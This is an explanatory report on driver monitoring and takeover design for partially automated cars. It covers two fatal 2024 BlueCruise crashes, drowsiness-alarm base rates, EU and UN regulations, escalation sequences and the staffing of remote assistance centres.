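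PERCLOS, the usual measure of eyelid closure, is the percentage of time, often over a minute, in which the lids cover at least 80% of the pupils. In laboratory research for the US government in the 1990s, it tracked lapses on the psychomotor vigilance test better than the other drowsiness measures tested. But averaging over a minute can hide a short sleep. If ordinary blinks close a driver's eyes for 2 seconds in a minute and the driver also nods off for 3 seconds, PERCLOS is 5/60, or about 8%. A system with a threshold of 15% would give no alarm, although a car at 110 km/h would have travelled 92 metres while the driver slept. A high reading also does not prove that the driver is missing hazards, since the drowsy participants in the night-driving experiment by Scanlon and colleagues still judged nearly all the parked cars correctly.

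Cars can also detect drowsiness from erratic steering, but only while the driver is steering. Ford's drowsiness feature works this way, and Ford's camera detects only distraction. The cars in both crashes below therefore could not detect drowsiness while the automation was steering.

The main reason to measure physiological signals is that they can change while a driver's visible behaviour stays the same. But heart rate also responds to coffee, an argument or a hot cabin, and resting rates differ between people, so the system needs a baseline for each driver. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such signals add. Drivers in a simulator had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task, then took over from the automation when they met a pedestrian or a crash scene. The researchers measured skin conductance, heart rate variability and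 activity in the front of the brain.

The type of hazard affected the takeover most. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than crash scenes. The tasks had smaller effects on vehicle control, and the signals from the body and brain followed no consistent pattern. A monitor that measures only the driver therefore lacks some information needed to predict a takeover. However, a conversation impairs a driver only mildly compared with sleep or drunkenness, so the experiment doesn't show that the driver's state matters little in general.

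### Looking at the road without perceiving a hazard

A driver can look at a hazard and still not respond. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes, then put a stationary car or a rubbish bag in its path. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 still hit the object while looking at it, apparently because many of them expected the car to deal with it.

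A gaze monitor would have rated those drivers as attentive. It would do the same for someone whose mind has wandered, or who glances up too briefly to take in the scene. Gaze away from the road is therefore good evidence that the driver is not watching, but gaze towards it is much weaker evidence of attention. Two fatal crashes in the US in 2024 show the danger of a system treating the two as equally reliable.

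### San Antonio: a timer that brief glances could reset

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for 1,300 feet, or nearly 12 seconds at that speed.

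Neither the driver nor the car braked. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it worried about false alarms and sudden braking. Ford also did not expect its emergency braking to recognise a stationary car at such speeds in the dark. Avoiding the Honda therefore depended almost entirely on the driver.

BlueCruise alerts the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road, but a 0.2-second glance back resets the timer. The driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked back and forth between the central screen (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). He was looking away from the road for four of the five seconds, yet the system rated him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

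The reset rule would even allow a driver to spend 96% of the time not watching the road without ever receiving an alert, by repeatedly looking away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 seconds.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, also counts repeated short glances. As NTSB describes Euro NCAP's rule, a system must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver had received two alerts for long glances, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Each audible alert came after five seconds of looking away, or eight if the driver was looking at the instrument panel.

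The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But this total includes the whole glance before the first alert, and most of that glance came before the 30 seconds began. Without that earlier part, the total is at least 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches Euro NCAP's limit.

The rule might have triggered a warning, depending on how long he looked up after each alert. If he never looked at the road for two seconds at a time, the count would have reached 10 at least 8 seconds before the crash. If he looked up for two seconds after both alerts, it would have reached no more than 5 before the crash. Euro NCAP also requires an alert after a single three-second glance away from the road, so both recorded alerts would have come at least two seconds earlier.

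Earlier alerts might not have prevented the crash, because the driver was looking at the screen again three seconds after the second alert. The NTSB argues that designs that keep the driver involved are a stronger approach than warnings. One such design shares steering between the driver and the car, but it works only in systems that require hands on the wheel.

### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

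Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra on a motorway in Philadelphia and pushed it into a stopped Toyota Prius, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. The Ford's driver had been drinking, and her car was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The system alerted her for looking away 26 seconds before the crash. But for the last five seconds, it recorded her as looking at the windscreen and rated her as attentive with high confidence.

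The monitoring camera photographed her two seconds before impact, facing forwards with her eyes open and holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated her position in a parked Mach-E, using another driver and a phone. Whenever he looked at the phone, held upright or sideways, the system recorded his gaze as on the windscreen. The camera was on the steering column, facing the driver, so most of the phone was outside its view. The software could estimate the direction of his gaze but could not detect that the phone was blocking his view of the road.

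The test used one person, who was three inches taller than the driver in the crash, and investigators couldn't examine the driver's phone. NTSB therefore calls her phone use likely but not certain. The test is much stronger evidence of the flaw in the system than of her phone use, since one person is enough to show that the system can mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road.

A second camera with a view of the driver's hands could help close this gap. The system could also check whether the driver has looked towards the hazards the car has detected. Azimi and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which attention to relevant parts of the road scene was associated with better situation awareness. But this check works only for hazards the car can detect. In the Philadelphia crash, the car's sensors first registered a stationary vehicle in its path 0.4 seconds before impact, with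 a confidence of zero on a scale where emergency braking required five.

### Sunglasses, low sun and differences between faces

Most driver-facing cameras use near-infrared light, which people can't see, so they work at night and through many sunglasses. But some sunglass lenses block infrared, so the system has to rely on head pose and will miss glances made with the eyes alone. Low sun can overwhelm the camera's own lighting or cast sharp shadows across the face. It also makes drivers squint, which can look like drowsiness. A hat or mask can hide part of the face, and a hand at the top of the wheel can block a camera on the steering column.

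Looking down creates a similar problem because the eyelids lower with the eyes. In the photograph taken two seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver's left eye appeared closed and his right eye partly open. Gaze data showed that he was alternating between the road and the central screen at the time. Software that relied only on his eyelids could easily have misclassified distraction as sleepiness.

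A fixed threshold for eyelid closure will produce more false alarms for people with narrow eyes or drooping lids. In 2022, a motoring blogger in China complained that his XPeng car kept mistaking his naturally narrow eyes for a sign that he was falling asleep. Euro NCAP requires test drivers with a range of attributes, and its 2023 protocol specified eyelid openings of 6 to 14 millimetres and a full range of skin tones. But a test with a few drivers can't establish the error rate for each group, so manufacturers need to run larger trials and report each group's rate separately.

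A system can measure how wide each driver's eyes normally open. This baseline will be wrong if the driver is already sleepy when it is measured, so the system should take it over several trips. When the camera can't find the eyes, the system should record the driver's state as unknown rather than assume the driver is attentive.

### Why most drowsiness alarms can be false

Drowsiness is rare in ordinary driving, so most alarms from even a fairly accurate detector can be false. Suppose a driver is drowsy in 1% of minutes, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80% (it gives an alarm in 80% of drowsy minutes) and a specificity of 95% (it stays silent in 95% of alert minutes). The table shows the expected results over 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours.

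| | Drowsy | Alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Minutes with an alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, are correct. An alert driver would get a false alarm about every 20 minutes and would probably learn to ignore the system or look for a way to turn it off.

Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help. Even if it caught every drowsy minute, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Raising its specificity from 95% to 99.5% would increase that share to 62% at the original sensitivity.

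The detector could also require two drowsy readings in a row before sounding an alarm. If its errors were independent from one minute to the next, 72% of alarms would be correct, but it would catch only 64% of pairs of drowsy minutes. In practice the errors are not independent, because a driver with narrow eyes or the sun in their face will produce the same false reading minute after minute.

The time of day and the length of the trip can provide better evidence. If drivers are drowsy in 20% of minutes at 4 a.m., 80% of the original detector's alarms at that hour would be correct. A system that uses this information can therefore react to weaker signs at night than in the morning. But a night-shift worker driving home at 8 a.m. may be very sleepy, so the system shouldn't rule out drowsiness just because it is daytime.

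### Privacy

Drivers may reasonably worry about who can see images from a camera that films their face on every trip. In 2023, Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared private recordings from customers' cars with one another. Employers could also use a record of every yawn and glance to discipline professional drivers and remote operators.

A monitoring system can work without keeping much of this information. EU law requires drowsiness and distraction warning systems to process data within a closed system, not to share it with third parties, and to delete it immediately after processing. The software needs the current gaze direction and a short history, but not a video archive or the driver's identity.

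Ford's cars collected more than that, though not always continuously. The monitoring module saves six seconds of gaze data and one photograph when a crash triggers it, and separate programmes send data to Ford wirelessly. Drivers must consent to data sharing when they first activate BlueCruise, but they can opt out later and keep using it. Ford removes identifying details for its own analysis but can still link data to an individual car for an investigation.

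Without these records, investigators would not have found out how the timer failed in San Antonio. Recording a few seconds around a crash seems a reasonable compromise, provided drivers know about it and the law limits who can obtain the data. Continuous video is harder to justify for private motorists.

### Rules and ratings in Europe and the US

The EU requires warnings for both drowsiness and distraction, while the US has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring.

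| Rule or rating | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU drowsiness warning | Mandatory in all new vehicles since July 2024 | A warning at level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale |
| EU distraction warning | Mandatory in all new vehicles since July 2026 | A warning after a long look away from the road |
| Euro NCAP | Voluntary rating | Detection of long glances, repeated short ones and phone use |
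| IIHS | Voluntary rating | Head and eye tracking, detection of phone use, resistance to tampering |
| US federal rules | No standard | – |

The EU drowsiness rule is less demanding than it looks, because a system can pass if it detects, on average, more than 40% of cases in which drivers are sleepy enough to need a warning. At 40% sensitivity and the false-alarm rate from the example above, only about 7% of alarms would be correct. The rule also allows manufacturers to use steering behaviour to detect drowsiness, so a car that meets it may be unable to detect a sleepy driver while the car is steering itself.

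The distraction rule came into force in stages. According to Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU legislation, it became mandatory for all new vehicles in the categories it covers on 7 July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) requires a warning when a driver looks well below the road for about 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or about 6 seconds at lower speeds. The rule addresses single long glances, so it would not have required a warning for the short glances in the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash.

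According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), a UN forum adopted a similar text, based on the EU rule, in March 2026. Other countries that apply the UN text will probably have the same gap.

Euro NCAP's ratings go further than the law but are voluntary. Auto Express reports that from 2026, attention and drowsiness monitoring is worth 25 points instead of 2, which gives manufacturers a much stronger reason to improve it. According to the NTSB, the October 2025 protocol sets limits of 3 seconds for a single glance away from the road and 10 seconds in total within a 30-second period. Euro NCAP has since published a newer version, the *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which manufacturers should check their designs against.

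In the US, IIHS began rating partial automation in 2024. Its tests use a rectangular object to stand in for a phone, and include attempts to defeat the steering sensor with a weight. NTSB notes that IIHS and Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems. That comparison sets a low standard, since IIHS gave 11 of the first 14 systems it rated, including BlueCruise, its lowest overall grade.

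NTSB can recommend changes but can't require them. In 2020, it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to develop a monitoring standard with SAE International and then make it mandatory. NHTSA said SAE International showed little interest, and in 2025 it told NTSB that it had enough expertise to develop a standard alone. NHTSA presented early research results that November but had made no regulatory progress by NTSB's March 2026 report.

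NTSB (2026) wrote to both NHTSA and Ford in April and asked for replies within 90 days. It wants monitoring systems to warn about accumulated short glances, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and alert drivers soon enough to minimize the time they look away from the road. The recommendation to NHTSA covers all new passenger vehicles capable of Level 2 automation, and the one to Ford covers only its new vehicles, so neither would fix the cars already on the road.

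## Warning the person, and stopping safely when no one responds

A car that detects an unresponsive driver usually gives a mild signal first, adds stronger ones if the driver doesn't react, and finally stops. The designer has to choose the signals, the delays between them and where the car stops.

### From early notice to lockout

| Step | What triggers it | What it assumes about the person | How it goes wrong |
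|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice | A known event ahead, such as a motorway exit | Can plan ahead and remember | The person forgets it, or ignores it after too many needless notices |
| Takeover request (Level 3) or attention warning (Level 2) | An approaching limit, or eyes or hands away for too long | Is awake and can perceive the signal | A film drowns it out, or its meaning is unclear |
| Stronger alert | No response within a few seconds | Missed or ignored the first signal | It startles the person into wrenching the wheel |
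| Slowing | Still no response | Will notice the braking, or needs more time | A following driver runs into the car |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | No response by the deadline, or a severe fault | Can't or won't drive | The car stops somewhere dangerous, or the person wakes and grabs the wheel halfway |
| Call for help | The start or end of the manoeuvre | May be ill | There is no phone signal, or heavy sleepers cause false calls |
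| Lockout | Repeated or prolonged inattention | Wants to keep using the system | Restarting the car clears it, or the driver defeats the monitoring |

A sequence of warnings is weak if every step depends on the same ability. A deaf driver won't hear three increasingly loud sounds, so a stronger alert should add a different kind of signal as well as more volume. The car also has to skip steps when a fault leaves no time for them.

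Early notice works only for events the car can foresee. *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions* describes a simulator experiment with two versions of this notice, a countdown and a moving bar, for people using a smartphone or the car's central screen. Both versions show how much time is left, so the person can finish a sentence and put the phone down. The takeover request then came as a sound and a warning on the head-up display.

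New car models in the EU have had to include an automatic emergency call since 2018, but crash sensors trigger it. A car that stops gently with an unconscious driver may therefore not call for help unless its designers make the minimal risk manoeuvre trigger the call too.

### Visual, sound and vibration alerts

Yoon, Kim and Ji (2019) compared three kinds of alert, alone and in every combination, for drivers who were talking on the phone or watching a video. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* lists the mean takeover times in seconds, with standard deviations in brackets.

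| Alert | Phone conversation | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 (1.10) | 2.42 (1.09) |
| Vibration | 2.49 (1.35) | 2.18 (1.33) |
| Sound | 2.32 (1.29) | 2.23 (1.27) |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 (0.91) | 1.88 (0.80) |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 (0.99) | 2.05 (0.99) |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 (1.08) | 1.97 (0.95) |
| All three | 2.22 (1.07) | 1.95 (1.07) |

The slowest mean (2.56 seconds) and the fastest (1.88 seconds) differ by 0.68 seconds, but they come from different alerts and different tasks. Adding vibration to a visual alert saved 0.41 seconds during a phone conversation and 0.54 seconds during a video. Drivers on the phone took 0.19 seconds longer on average than those watching a video for the same alert.

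Within each task, drivers responded faster to every pair of signals than to any single signal, by an average of 0.31 seconds, or about 9 metres at 110 km/h. A third signal brought no clear further gain. *The effects of takeover request modalities on highly automated car control transitions*, the paper on the experiment, reports no significant interaction between alert and task, so there is no good evidence that the best alert depends on what the driver is doing.

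Combining two warning signals may help slow responders more than the averages suggest, perhaps because a driver who misses one signal can still catch the other. During a phone conversation, a driver two standard deviations slower than average would need 5.2 seconds to respond to vibration alone and 4.0 seconds to respond to vibration with a visual alert. The mean response times differ by only a third of a second.

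The differences in speed between pairs of alert types are too small to guide the choice. A visual alert can show what is wrong, but only to someone who sees it. Sound reaches people wherever they are looking. Vibration works in a noisy cabin, though a thick coat or a rough road can mask it. A sensible default is sound and vibration together, with a short message that gives the reason.

### Hearing loss, sleep, startle and habituation

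Age-related hearing loss usually affects high pitches first, so high-pitched alarms are a poor choice for older drivers. In a fire safety study, Bruck and Thomas (2007) tested alarms on sleeping adults who were hard of hearing. A low 520 Hz tone woke about 92% of them, while a high-pitched alarm of similar loudness woke 56%. A vibrating bed woke about 80% and a strobe light 27%. The signals lasted 30 seconds, which is longer than most takeover requests, and a car seat vibrates even when there is no alarm. The percentages therefore don't transfer to cars, but they are a good reason to avoid high-pitched tones and not to rely on lights to wake anyone.

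A sudden loud sound can also make people tense up and act before they look. A sound that starts at a clearly audible level and gets louder over a second or two should reduce this risk. But if a collision is two seconds away, there isn't time for the sound to build gradually, and automatic braking is a better response than any alarm.

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. Drivers can also respond less because they have learned that a signal is usually false. In laboratory experiments by Bliss and colleagues (1995), most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. In the earlier example, 14% of the drowsiness detector's alarms were true. If drivers behaved the same way with that detector, they would respond to about one alarm in seven.

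Takeover experiments can't measure well how people respond to warnings after months of use, because practice has the largest effect on responses in a short session. An owner who has had 200 attention warnings in six months, most of them while looking at the road, may respond very differently from a participant in an experiment.

### What UN Regulations 157 and 171 require

Under UN Regulation 157, a Level 3 car must escalate an unanswered takeover request within four seconds and, unless it is stationary, add vibration or another signal the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally at least 10 seconds after the request began. It switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², although it may brake harder briefly to rouse the driver. The driver can't use the system again until the next engine start.

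UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems. For speeds above 10 km/h, the original text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), sets these time limits for when a driver looks away and does not look back.

| Seconds after looking away | Latest point for |
|---|---|
| 5 | A request to look at the road |
| 8 | A stronger request, with sound or vibration |
| 13 | An instruction to take unassisted control immediately |
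| 18 | The start of an automatic stop |

At 110 km/h, the car would travel 550 metres in those 18 seconds and about 117 more while braking at 4 m/s², or about 667 metres in total. Under Regulation 157, a Level 3 car with an unresponsive user could travel about 420 metres between the request and standstill if the manoeuvre began after 10 seconds. A Level 2 car with an inattentive driver can therefore travel further before stopping, even though it needs supervision and the Level 3 car does not. Manufacturers can make Level 2 cars act sooner, and this difference is a good reason to do so.

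The hands-on sequence can take longer if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. The first request may then come after 10 seconds with no hands on the wheel, a stronger one after 20 and the stop after 30.

The UNECE regulation also counts a driver as looking back at the road after as little as 200 milliseconds. A glance that short reset the timer before the San Antonio crash. Manufacturers must have a strategy for repeated short glances away from the road, but the regulation leaves the details to them. It also states that current monitoring can't directly detect when a driver's mind is elsewhere.

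Countries have since extended what Level 2 cars may do. The first series of amendments took effect on 26 September 2025, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) says it permits manoeuvres that the system starts itself and allows systems to skip hands-on requests. Countries have adopted a second series, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, and it will probably take effect in early 2027. It covers manoeuvres started by the system away from motorways, as well as stronger monitoring and warnings, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Another proposal, due for a vote in November 2026, would let cars skip hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on what GlobalAutoRegs calls "highway-like" roads.

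The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, warned in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that these changes open the door to risky technology. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* says that China asked for evidence that the earlier rules were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. The task force's chair replied that each series of amendments added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies. That reply provides no evidence of safety. Without hands-on requests, the escalation depends much more on the gaze camera, which failed to detect inattention in both Ford crashes.

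Regulation 157 has changed less, but the new UN Regulation 185 sets no fixed performance metrics and instead requires manufacturers to show in a safety case that handovers and fallback manoeuvres are safe, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. A manufacturer using the new rules will therefore have to justify its own escalation times. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027.

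### Where the car should stop

| Stopping place | What the car must be able to do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brake and keep roughly straight | Another vehicle hits it from behind |
| On the shoulder | Change lanes safely and find a clear space | A collision during the lane change, or a passing vehicle drifting into it |
| A chosen safe place, such as a lay-by | Keep driving reliably until it gets there | The car fails on the way, or medical help comes too late |

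Both fatal Ford crashes began with cars that had stopped in a motorway lane. A car that stops in its lane creates the same hazard for everyone behind it, including drivers relying on Level 2 systems.

In a hypothetical case, a car stops in a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, and 10 minutes pass before anyone protects it from traffic. About 100 vehicles will approach it in that time. If one driver in 5,000 fails to avoid the car, the chance of a collision is about 2%.

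Suppose there is a lay-by 3 kilometres ahead. If a Level 3 car in good working order crashes once per million kilometres, driving there would add a crash risk of 0.0003%. Even if the car had become 1,000 times as dangerous, the added risk would be 0.3%, well below 2%. It therefore makes sense to drive on to the lay-by when the only problem is a sleeping user, but a car with failing sensors may have to stop at once.

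The case for driving on is weaker at Level 2, because the system needs supervision and nobody is providing it. If it needs a human to intervene once every 200 miles, the chance that it will need one within 3 kilometres is about 1%. Not every missed intervention would lead to a crash, but the safety margin is much smaller, so the nearest shoulder is usually a better choice than a distant lay-by.

Under UNECE Regulation 171, a Level 2 car that can propose or start its own lane changes must be able to change lanes during an automatic stop on a motorway. It must be designed to aim for a slower or emergency lane where this is possible and safe. Cars that can't propose or start lane changes may stop in their current lane.

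A shoulder isn't safe for long either. It may be too narrow for the car, and the person may wake up confused and step out into traffic. The car should keep its hazard lights on, tell the occupants which side to get out on and unlock the doors for rescuers.

The main reason not to drive far to a better stopping place is that the person may be ill. After a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% for each minute without resuscitation. The car should therefore call for help when it starts the stopping manoeuvre. An operator who speaks into the cabin can also wake someone who is only asleep and cancel an unneeded ambulance.

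### Whether alerts and lockouts change behaviour

Alerts change drivers' behavior over several weeks, though not always as designers intend. In the month-long IIHS study of Tesla's Autopilot, escalated alerts became about two-thirds less common. But the drivers also learned the timing of the alerts, and spent more time around them on other activities and with both hands off the wheel. They had learned to stop the alerts quickly, which isn't the same as watching the road. Counting only alerts would suggest an improvement, so trials should also measure the total time drivers look away.

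There is less evidence on lockouts, and no published trial seems to have followed drivers for weeks with and without them. Tesla strengthened Autopilot's alerts and restrictions in a 2023 recall of about two million US cars. This gives little reassurance, because the US regulator opened an inquiry into the remedy in 2024 after further crashes.

Regulation 171 requires only a mild lockout. At a minimum, the manufacturer must disable the system for the rest of the trip when prolonged inattention has triggered more than one automatic stop procedure. A driver could therefore sleep through one such stop and still use the system on the same trip. Restarting the car ends the lockout. A lockout that lasted until the next day would be harder to evade, but it would also unfairly restrict drivers whose faces the camera tracks poorly.

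Critics of strict alerts say that annoyed drivers will turn the system off or defeat it, and both happen. In a large US field test by Flannagan and colleagues (2016), drivers had lane departure warnings switched off about half the time, and less often when the warning was a seat vibration rather than a beep. Companies have also sold steering wheel weights that imitate a driver's hand, and in 2018 the US regulator ordered one seller to stop.

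Drivers who stop using a Level 2 system probably lose little safety, since Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. They would lose more if the same switch also turned off automatic emergency braking, so designers should give the two separate switches. Defeating the monitor is much worse because the automation then runs with nothing checking the driver. Fewer false alarms would reduce the temptation, and a camera combined with a steering sensor is harder to fool than a steering sensor alone. Designers can test the objection by recording how often drivers switch the system off or tamper with it, and how attentive the remaining users are.

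## Staffing remote control centres, train cabs, cockpits and ships

Employers can require their staff to use a monitoring system, whereas private motorists can turn off one that annoys them. Employers can also choose who does the job, train them, limit their hours and provide a colleague to take over. But they must also manage night shifts, handovers between colleagues and, in some control centres, one person helping many vehicles.

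*Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses* (Calvert, Parkin and colleagues, 2019) reviewed how British operators prepare their drivers. Two large bus companies gave recruits about three weeks of main training and then a period on real routes with a mentor. Train operators test applicants for many abilities, including understanding the vehicle, reacting to events outside it and taking responsibility for safety.

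Operators designed these tests for drivers, but supervising is a different job. Calvert and colleagues describe an experiment by Saxby and colleagues in which passive fatigue made people worse at braking or steering in an emergency, while active fatigue did not. Someone who copes well with driving a busy bus route may therefore be poor at monitoring an automated one. A better selection test would include a long spell of monitoring followed by a sudden fault.

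### Remote driving and remote advice

Any delay on the data link adds to a remote driver's reaction time, because the picture takes time to reach the control centre and the command takes time to get back. If each direction takes 150 milliseconds, the vehicle responds 0.3 seconds later than it would with the same driver on board. In that time it travels about 4 metres at 50 km/h and 9 metres at 110 km/h.

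Delay also makes steering less stable. The driver sees the effect of each correction late, may correct again in the meantime and can start to weave. People can partly adapt to a constant delay by steering earlier, but a varying delay is harder to allow for.

Remote drivers also lose motion cues. A driver in the car feels braking through the seat and a loss of grip through the steering wheel, but a remote driver must judge both from video, often with a narrower view and a weaker sense of depth. Remote drivers may therefore notice a skid late or misjudge their speed. A moving seat or a steering wheel that reproduces road forces can restore some of these cues, but with the same delay as the video.

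Remote assistants avoid most of these problems because the vehicle still controls itself. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven US companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that nobody has established a delay limit for remote assistance. An assistant advising a stationary car needs seconds to understand the scene, so an extra tenth of a second matters little unless the scene is changing quickly.

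Wrong advice is a bigger danger. All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would ignore unsafe suggestions. But according to the senator's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. In its report, the office asks whether delay or the lack of a US driving licence played a part, but it has no evidence of either. A car can use its sensors to check a suggested path for cyclists. It is much less able to check an answer about what a scene means, because it requests that help when its software can't interpret the scene with confidence.

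### What seven companies disclosed in 2026

Senator Markey wrote to the companies in February 2026, and their replies describe working conditions they had rarely made public. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, says its assistants can't drive the vehicles and that a lorry will pull over safely if nobody answers its call. The table combines the replies with the delays the senator's office reported.

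| Company | Staff location | Working hours | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Mostly 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m., with 80 minutes of breaks | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | Not disclosed | 300 to the operator, 80 back |
| Nuro | US | Not disclosed | 200 |
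| Tesla | Texas, California | 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Typically nine-hour shifts, including nights | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | US | Not disclosed | At worst 333 |

Tesla's staff do both kinds of remote work. Tesla said in its reply that operators may take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph, with a maximum of 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds. Direct control is a reasonable way to move a car out of a dangerous place, but the operator needs a remote driver's training and fitness. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, and says it has never used the tool outside training.

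About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and no other company in the inquiry uses overseas staff. The extra 100 milliseconds of delay matters little when assistants are advising a slow or stationary car. Employing staff abroad could reduce fatigue, because 4 a.m. in California is early evening in Manila. Waymo hasn't said whether it divides the hours between its sites to use the time difference. Its letter lists a typical shift from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. but doesn't give the location.

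Markey's office also objects that Waymo's overseas staff hold Philippine driving licences rather than US ones. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules and retrains all its agents every six months. A licence is some evidence that a person knows the rules, but getting one also requires abilities that an assistant may not need. For example, a few of Motional's assistants have no licence because of a physical disability. It would be more relevant to test whether assistants can recognise a school bus stop, a police officer's signal or a closed road in the cities where the vehicles operate than to require either country's licence.

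The companies' fatigue policies differ in how safely staff can admit to being tired. Aurora bans retaliation against staff who report fatigue, and May Mobility removes tired assistants from duty without disciplining them. Tesla says operators who report symptoms don't have to continue, but also that drowsiness leads to immediate removal and possibly dismissal, which may discourage operators who need the job from reporting it.

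The US has no federal standards for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports Senator Edward Markey's concerns about safety, national security and privacy. His office says he also wrote to the head of the federal road safety regulator when he published his findings (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In Britain, the Law Commission recommended in 2023 that the government ban remote driving from abroad, partly because the authorities would struggle to enforce the law against a driver in another country.

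### How many vehicles one person can help

Every company refused to tell Markey how often its vehicles request help, and Waymo also withheld its ratio of vehicles to operators. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. This ratio overstates how many vehicles each agent supports, because some of the fleet will be charging or under repair.

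The same figures give an upper bound on the average agent time available per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, while the cars provide about 400,000 rides. That is at most 1.8 minutes per ride, including time agents spend waiting for a call. Even with such a low average, vehicles can wait a long time for help when several call at once.

A simple queue shows how waits build up. Suppose one operator supports six vehicles, each of which calls every 20 minutes on average, and a call takes two minutes on average. The operator gets 0.3 calls a minute and is busy for 0.3 × 2 = 60% of the time. The mean wait before the operator answers is

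W = ρ × s ÷ (1 − ρ)

where s is the mean length of a call and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. This gives 0.6 × 2 ÷ 0.4 = 3 minutes.

If fatigue lengthens the average call to 2.5 minutes, the operator is busy for 75% of the time and the mean wait is 0.75 × 2.5 ÷ 0.25 = 7.5 minutes. This 25% increase in call length makes the mean wait two and a half times as long and raises the share of vehicles that wait more than ten minutes from 8% to 28%.

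| Vehicles per operator | Mean wait with 2-minute calls | Mean wait with 2.5-minute calls |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 5 | 2.0 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 6 | 3.0 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 7 | 4.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| 8 | 8.0 minutes | The queue keeps growing |

The effect on safety depends on where the vehicles wait. In the earlier example of a car stopped in a motorway lane, a three-minute wait for an operator to start helping carries a collision risk of about 0.6%, and a 7.5-minute wait about 1.5%.

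In the model, calls arrive at random at a constant average rate, and most are short but a few are very long. One operator answers them in order without breaks, and every vehicle waits until its call is answered. If every call took exactly the average time, the waits would be half as long. With only six vehicles, the constant rate also overstates the waits, because a vehicle that is already waiting can't make another call. If each vehicle instead runs for 20 minutes between the end of one call and the start of the next, the mean waits are about 1.3 and 2.1 minutes. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers, which would shorten the queue further.

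Real calls can also bunch together, which makes waits longer. If fog stops all six vehicles at once, the last one waits while the operator handles the other five, which takes about 10 minutes if the operator is fresh and 12.5 if tired. A centre should staff for its worst plausible hour as well as its average one.

Vehicles wait less for help when operators share them. Two operators who jointly support 12 vehicles are each as busy as one who supports six, but the mean wait falls from 3 minutes to 1.1, or from 7.5 to 3.2 with the longer calls, because a vehicle waits only when both operators are occupied. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are in real time and can call in more of them, transfer sessions to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. The last option is the most dependable in fog, when staff elsewhere may be busy too.

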